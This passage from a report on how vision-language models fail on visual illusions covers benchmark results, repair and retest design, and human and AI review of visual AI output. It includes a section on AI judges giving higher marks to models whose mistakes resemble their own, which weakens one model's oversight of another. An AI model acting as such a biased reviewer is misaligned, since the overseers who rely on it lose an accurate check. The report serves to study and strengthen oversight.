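| Gemma-3-27B | 30.5% | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 31.6% | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40.3% | −2.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 39.7% | −5.2 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 37.5% | −5.7 |

Five of the six open models did worse even with the view that suited them better. With crops, InternVL3.5-38B gave the usual wrong answer slightly less often, but it gave more unclear answers and fewer correct ones. On counting questions, the best view lowered average accuracy by 3.1 points. The researchers had prepared the views around the right part of each image, so a model that has to choose its own crops could do worse.

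A tester should report results both with and without tools, because only the score without them measures the model's own vision, and the tools may not be available wherever people use the model. A model may also leave its tools unused, as o4-mini did on most of the VLMBias illusion questions. It therefore helps to run the test three ways: without tools, with optional tools, and with the correct crop supplied. If only the supplied crop helps, the model has trouble deciding where or when to look. If the crop doesn't help either, better zoom tools are unlikely to solve the problem.

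### Training on images with opposite answers

Wang and Wang suggest retraining the model with altered illusions added to the training data. But if the answer for every altered figure is "different" and the originals are missing, the model can learn to say "different" whenever it recognises a famous figure. Including each figure twice, once with equal targets and once with unequal ones, prevents this because the model can no longer work out the answer from recognising the figure alone.

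Alam's experiments with board games show the danger of training on only one of two opposing rules. Each finished board had one winner under the usual rule and another under a reversed rule, such as three in a row loses. When Alam trained two small Qwen models on one rule, they improved on that rule and fell below their original accuracy on the other. Training on both rules in two games improved their results on two games that were not in the training data.

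Other results vary in how far the training carries over:

- Alam also trained the Qwen models to count legs on simple computer-drawn animals. Their accuracy on VLMBias animals rose from 0% to 22–35%, and they still counted ordinary animals well, so they had not simply learned to add a leg. They improved much less on other objects.
- Burden and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the single-colour version of their digit search, with up to 49 other digits. A hundred examples brought a substantial gain, which extended to displays with up to 99, but not to the version that combined shape with colour.
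- *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports much broader transfer. After training only on comparisons of squiggles, Gemma3-4B scored 99.3% on complex mazes. It could not have memorised the mazes, so it had apparently learned something general about comparing shapes.

In *Beyond What Meets the Eye*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained five open models on photographs with misleading appearances, and accuracy rose by 15.2 points on average. The training tasks covered skills such as locating objects and describing scenes, not the test questions themselves. But 600 of the 1,000 training images came from the same benchmark as the 304 test images, and the researchers didn't reserve any type of illusion for testing. The models may have become better at understanding scenes, or they may have learned that photographs in this collection contain a trick. Training another copy of each model on ordinary photographs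 alone would help separate these explanations.

No published study appears to have trained a current multimodal model on pairs of classic illusions and then tested it on illusion families that were not in its training data, so it is unknown whether such training would improve its perception of illusions in general.

### Retesting after a repair

A retest has to include material that the repair could not have been fitted to:

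1. Before designing the repair, set aside whole families of illusions. If the developers work with figures of length and size, they can keep those of colour and orientation for the retest. A new Müller-Lyer drawing shows only whether the repair works on other Müller-Lyer drawings.
2. Draw new images from fresh random seeds, and run both the old and the repaired version on them. Vary the colours, positions and question wording, in case the repair depends on orange targets or the word "aligned".
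3. Keep some images private and record every use of them. Developers who adjust a repair after each score gradually fit it to those images, even if the model never trains on them.
4. Score originals, reversed images, real-difference images and controls separately. Add ordinary charts, photographs and pages of text.
5. Ask the appearance question as well if users will need it. A program that deletes the circles around the targets also deletes the reason one of them looks bigger.

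It is easy to forget to check whether training on illusions has made a model worse at ordinary images. When Rostamkhani and colleagues trained BLIP-2, a small open model, on hidden animals, its accuracy on them rose from 32.64% to 67.55%, but its accuracy on ordinary animal pictures fell from 100% to 69.10%. CLIP, trained on the same data, improved from 42.64% to 94.36% on the hidden animals and lost only 0.4 percentage points on the ordinary ones.

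Suppose a new prompt gives the following invented results, where the model can answer only "same" or "different":

| Images | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals, targets equal | 90% | 50% | −40 |
| Real-difference images | 20% | 50% | +30 |
| Controls, targets equal | 96% | 95% | −1 |
| Controls, targets different | 70% | 71% | +1 |
| Ordinary charts | 85% | 85% | 0 |

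Reporting only the real-difference images would show a gain of 30 points. If the test contained ten of these for every original, as VI-Probe does, overall accuracy on the illusions would rise from 26% to 50%. If both kinds had equal weight, it would fall from 55% to 50%.

Before the prompt change, the model answered "same" for 90% of the originals and 80% of the real-difference images, so its answers depended slightly on the targets. Afterwards, it answered "same" for half of each, as it would if it were guessing at random. Its results on the controls hardly changed, which means it can still compare bare targets. The new prompt stopped the model from repeating the textbook answer but did not get it to compare the targets when the inducers are present.

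The tester should decide in advance the largest acceptable loss in accuracy, such as five percentage points on any kind of image. At an accuracy of about 90%, measuring a change to within five points takes roughly 280 images of each kind, usually fewer if both versions of the model see the same images. If a repair passes on the families of figures its developers used but fails on others, they can still use it for those families, as long as they don't describe it as a general improvement in the model's vision.

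## Using the results when people must check visual AI

Even a repaired model will sometimes misread an image, and many organisations rely on a person to notice the error. Whether the person notices depends partly on whether the image misleads them too.

| Whom the image misleads | The reviewer looks at the image | The reviewer reads only the model's description |
|---|---|---|
| Both, in the same way | The reviewer agrees with the wrong answer | The wrong answer passes unless it conflicts with something else the reviewer knows |
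| Only the model | The reviewer can notice and correct the error | The wrong answer passes unless it sounds implausible |
| Only the reviewer | The reviewer may replace a right answer with a wrong one | The right answer stands |

A photograph of a mug full of milk in *Beyond What Meets the Eye* could belong in the first row. The milk's white surface looks like the base of an upside-down mug. When Yang and colleagues asked a model for a plan to put a straw in the mug, its first step was to turn the mug over, which would spill the milk. A reviewer who also sees an upside-down mug would approve the plan.

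The altered animals in VLMBias belong in the second row, because people who had time to look usually counted the legs correctly and the models almost never did. A reviewer with the picture would catch nearly all of these errors, but errors that come from prior knowledge are especially hard to spot from a description alone. Someone who reads only "the dog has four legs" has no reason to doubt it, because it matches what they expect.

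In the third row, the model may correctly report that two patches have the same grey value, and the reviewer may overrule it because one patch looks lighter. People did worse than GPT-4o on the classic distortions in IllusionVQA, so this risk is real. But a reviewer's illusions can also be useful. *Illusions in Humans and AI*, by Yang and colleagues, gives the example of Mach bands, an illusion that helps radiologists see faint boundaries between tissues by exaggerating the contrast where two shades meet.

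### How often both are wrong

Let p be the share of items the model gets wrong, q the share the reviewer gets wrong, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Then

P(both wrong) = pq + ρ√[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)].

If a model errs on a fraction p of items and the person checking it errs on a fraction q, both are wrong on pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)) of items, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. When each errs on 10% of items, both are wrong on 1% if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), but on 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5. When p and q are equal, ρ equals error consistency, so a tester can use the measured error consistency as ρ.

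| Result on 1,000 items | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 855 |
| Only the model wrong | 90 | 45 |
| Only the reviewer wrong | 90 | 45 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 55 |

The model makes 100 errors in each column. The reviewer disagrees with 90 of them if the errors are independent, but with only 45 if the correlation is 0.5. The table assumes that each question has two possible answers and that the reviewer judges the image before seeing the model's answer. With more options, the model and reviewer could give different wrong answers, and their disagreement would then reveal a problem.

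Review reduces errors only if better evidence, such as a measurement, settles the disagreements between the reviewer and the model. If the reviewer's answer always stands, the final error rate is 10%, the same as for the model alone, because the reviewer is wrong on 100 of the 1,000 items in both columns. If better evidence settles the disagreements, only the shared errors remain, 10 or 55 in 1,000. Reaching the lower figure takes more work because there are 180 disagreements to settle instead of 90.

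### Whether people can anticipate a model's errors

A model with human-like errors is harder to check because reviewers may make the same errors, but its errors should be easier to anticipate. A designer who sees that a chart makes one bar look longer than it is can expect such a model to make the same mistake, and can redraw the chart. A reviewer who looks at the image will usually catch errors that no person would make, but nobody can predict those errors by looking at the image.

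People tend to predict a model's behaviour as if it were a person. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of how people generalise from one answer to performance on other questions. When mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people trusted them with questions they were likely to get wrong. The study used text, so it is only indirect evidence about images.

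Some strange errors are predictable, though. As Firestone's examples showed, people can sometimes guess an image classifier's odd labels. Testing can also make errors easier to predict. Someone who knows the VI-Probe results can expect GPT-5 to call two plainly different circles equal whenever they resemble a famous illusion, an error few people would otherwise expect. Reviewers may benefit more from a short list of such patterns than from an overall accuracy score.

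### When the reviewer sees the model's answer first

In most workplaces, the reviewer sees the model's answer before or along with the image. This encourages automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. For 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main set, the suggestion was deliberately wrong.

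When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25%, and the most experienced 46%. These figures show that a wrong suggestion can mislead even experts who have the image in front of them. They don't predict error rates in practice, because a clinic would not accept a system that was wrong on 12 of 40 images.

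This effect can be as damaging as a shared illusion. Suppose the reviewer's own errors are independent of the model's, but the reviewer accepts the model's answer without checking on half of the items. The share of items on which a model error passes is then

10% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 5.5%,

the same as with full attention and an error correlation of 0.5. If the reviewer both accepts half of the answers unchecked and shares the model's errors at that correlation, the share is 7.75%. A deployer who measures only how similarly the model and people see will therefore overestimate how much review helps.

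### Using a second model as the reviewer

A second model doesn't get tired, but it may make the same errors as the first. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their measure extends error consistency by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities that models give to each option.

The researchers divided 130 language models into five groups by accuracy on multiple-choice questions, then compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models. In a second experiment, nine models judged whether other models' free-text answers were correct, without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, the largest Qwen2.5 model marked 71% of answers from a small model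 in its own family as correct, compared with 67% of those from a larger Llama model. In the multiple-choice version, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the small Qwen2.5 model's 41%.

AI judges still gave higher marks to models similar to themselves after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge. But the models are now old, the questions were text only, and the design can't show that similarity causes the higher marks. The result supports measuring how often two particular models err together on the images in question, instead of assuming that models from different companies err independently.

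### Photographs that mislead at first glance

Most of the evidence so far comes from drawings or text, but people deploying a model need to know how often it will fail on real scenes. MSIBench (August 2026), the benchmark that includes the milk photograph, has 904 photographs of everyday scenes that give a false impression, most of them from websites where people share such pictures. Models must respond with a true-or-false judgement, a short answer or a plan of action.

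| Model | True or false | Short answer | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 85% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67% | 70% | 39% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 64% | 52% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 58% | 60% | 50% |
| Mean of closed models, all settings | 63% | 62% | 45% |
| Mean of open models, all settings | 54% | 48% | 29% |

Random guessing would score about 50% on an equal mix of true and false statements, so several models did only slightly better than chance. Nearly every model did worse at planning than at answering questions. A good score on questions about a scene is therefore weak evidence that a robot using the same model will act sensibly in it. The size of the drop is uncertain, because there are only 107 planning tasks and annotators picked photographs that suited those tasks. Longer reasoning helped some models a little and made Gemini slightly worse.

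Yang and colleagues also sorted the errors of Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on. In 46% of them, the model missed or misread something in the image, such as mistaking a second cat's ear for the first cat's fur. In 34%, it detected the right detail but used prior knowledge to misinterpret it, such as mistaking a shadow on a hippo for black straps. In 21%, it got the scene's layout wrong, such as mistaking a wall for a floor in a rotated picture. A reviewer who looked for a few seconds would probably catch many of these errors.

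The benchmark has no human scores, so it can't show which of the models' errors reviewers share. The photographs must have fooled someone to be posted, but people often work out such a picture on a second look. People did well on IllusionBench+, which supplied some of the photographs. A reviewer who has one second may therefore miss an error that they would catch in ten.

For half of the true-or-false and short-answer questions, the researchers put a description of the illusion before the question. This lowered the open models' accuracy by about 3.5 points on both types of question. The closed models lost about 2 points on true-or-false questions and gained about 1 on short answers. A reviewer who asks a model for a second opinion should therefore avoid telling it what they think they see.

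Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the questions and graded the short answers and plans. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that this could favour the top-scoring model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is related to it. The grading can't explain Flash's 13-point lead on the true-or-false questions, which needed no judge, but the choice of questions might have contributed to it.

### A score that depends on how often the picture misleads

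A warehouse camera may be used to check whether a box will fit between two shelves. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested models on this kind of task in November 2026, using computer-generated scenes of coloured blocks, balls, cylinders and cones on a grey floor. The models labelled statements as true or false for five relations: which object is closer, which is taller, whether two touch, whether one is between two others, and whether one would fit through a gap.

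Each relation has a shortcut that uses only the flat picture. To judge whether an object fits a gap, the shortcut is to compare their widths in pixels. In one scene, a cube spans 132 pixels and a gap spans 60, so the cube looks too wide because it is nearer the camera. The cube would fit, since it measures 1.12 units on the floor and the gap measures 1.85, but Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that it would not.

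The shortcut gives the right answer for exactly half of the statements, so a model that relies on it entirely scores 50%. Ordinary scenes are less demanding. When Dan placed the objects at random, the shortcuts for four of the relations were right for 82–99% of possible statements. If the shortcut misleads in a share m of a deployer's scenes, the expected accuracy is

(1 − m) × accuracy when the shortcut is right + m × accuracy when it is wrong.

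The last column of the table applies this with m = 10%. The other figures come from the 600 medium-difficulty statements, with the models set to low reasoning effort.

| Model | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong | Balanced test | If the shortcut misleads in 10% of scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 75% | 85.7% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 61% | 78.5% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 94% | 69% | 81.7% | 91.6% |

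GPT-5.5 is behind Gemini on the balanced test but slightly ahead in the last column. Both scores are correct, but which one applies to a deployer depends on how often the misleading case occurs in their setting. Reporting only GPT-5.5's 92.5% would also hide that about half of its errors fall in a tenth of the scenes.

Part of the difference between the columns has other causes. In the statements about touching, a third object hid the point of contact whenever the shortcut was wrong, and many of the misleading "between" cases were close to the threshold. The gap judgements are better evidence because accuracy was still 24 to 56 points lower when the shortcut was wrong, even after adjusting for distance, occlusion and other kinds of difficulty. More reasoning helped with the gap judgements, and at high effort GPT-5.5's accuracy on the misleading ones rose from 33% to 57%.

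Photographs gave similar results. Dan asked the three models which of two objects was closer to the camera in photographs from CV-Bench, an existing benchmark, and they scored 95–98%. The object lower in a photograph is usually the nearer one, but in 88 of the 600 photographs (15%) it was the farther one. Each model made 60–82% of its errors on those 88.

This clustering also weakens the case for using one model to check another. Dan's figures imply that GPT-5.5 erred on about 20% of the 88 photographs and Gemini on about 23%, compared with 1–2% of the others. Even if their errors were independent within each group, both models would be wrong on about 0.7% of all the photographs. Multiplying their overall error rates of 5.0% and 4.3% gives only 0.2%.

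Dan collected no human judgements, so it is unclear how many of these errors a person would share. People also underestimate depth when they look at real scenes. When Dan asked the models to draw each scene from above, Opus 5.5 corrected for about 60% of the picture's compression of depth, close to the roughly 50% that earlier research found for people. GPT-5.5 corrected for almost none of it on the medium scenes. A reviewer might therefore share some of Opus's errors and catch more of GPT-5.5's, although the human figure comes from real scenes rather than pictures.

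### Simple questions and repeated answers

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, took the opposite approach and looked for questions that are easy for people. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions, grouped into families of four close variants. It was published in November 2026 and tests 18 models from leading developers.

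The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on all the variants in a question family, the average fell to 85.8%. The best score under this stricter test was 92.4%, by GPT-6.2 Astra (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

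The 73% is a share of errors, so it depends on how many of the questions involve images and doesn't give an error rate for visual tasks. Kelly and colleagues also kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 had failed it, so errors are more common in the exam than on ordinary simple questions. The result is encouraging for reviewers in one respect, because most people would catch these errors if they looked.

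Inconsistent answers can be a sign of error, so a deployer can ask the same question several times in slightly different words and send the item to a person when the answers differ. This method misses consistent errors, such as those GPT-5 made in VI-Probe.

### What the law and developers provide

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, overrule that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. The article doesn't mention illusions or explicitly require that a reviewer see the original image.

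For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The second person helps less than they would if the two people's errors were independent, because illusions affect both of them. If each person is wrong on 10% of images and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5% of images, as with the model and reviewer above.

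None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The law firm summary in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* lists Sections 1–3 of Chapter III among the delayed parts, and Article 14 is in Section 2. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives two new dates:

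- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include biometric identification and some uses in employment and policing.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The Act's original text includes medical devices among these.

System cards, in which developers describe how they tested a new model, do not routinely include illusion or crowding tests. OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4V comes closest to reporting crowding. It describes the model sometimes merging two pieces of text that were close together in a scientific figure, producing terms that did not exist. Expert testers observed this, but the card gives no error rate and no comparison with wider spacings. The card for the exact model in use is worth checking, but deployers will usually have to run these tests themselves.

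### What a deployer can do

Testing should begin with the visual judgement the task requires. If a model reads dials, the tests should cover comparing positions and judging a small offset among nearby lines, while its answer to the duck-rabbit figure hardly matters. The images should come from the actual camera or software, at the resolution the model will receive, and the prompt and reasoning setting should match those in daily use. The test set should also include enough misleading images to measure accuracy on them separately, and a sample of ordinary images to show how common the misleading ones are.

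Reviewers should answer the same items as the model before they see its answers. *StateSight* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning, shows a simple way to sort the results. Thirty adults answered 60 items. An item counted as easy for people if at least 80% got it right and hard if fewer than 70% did, and the researchers checked whether neither, one or both of two models had solved it. Items that are hard for both people and models need a check that doesn't rely on sight. With 30 people, a score of 80% on an item has a margin of error of about 14 points, so some items will be misclassified. Estimating the overall rate of shared errors takes more items. For a rate of 5.5%, the margin is about two points with 500 items.

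During review, the software should show the original image at full size next to the model's answer, rather than a crop chosen by the model, which may leave out the detail the model missed. For important decisions, reviewers can record their own answer before the software reveals the model's. If that takes too long for every item, they can do it for a random sample, which also shows how often they would otherwise have agreed with an error. Including some images with answers known to be wrong also tests whether reviewers are still examining the images.

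Known weak cases should be measured even when the model and the reviewer agree. Software can read the grey values of two patches or count the pixels in two bars, and a chart's source data are better than either. But the measurement must supply any needed information that the image lacks. In CueClash, a zoom tool and the ability to run programs on the pixels reduced the shortcut's effect on Opus 5.5 by only about 5 points. Adding each object's distance from the camera to exact pixel measurements helped much more with gaps, so a warehouse would need a depth sensor or a floor plan to provide those distances.

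An ordinary program should also make the final comparison. Given those measurements and distances, a program judged 97% of the gaps correctly, while all three models still did worse when the picture was misleading. If the measured result looks wrong to a reviewer, they should measure again before overruling it.
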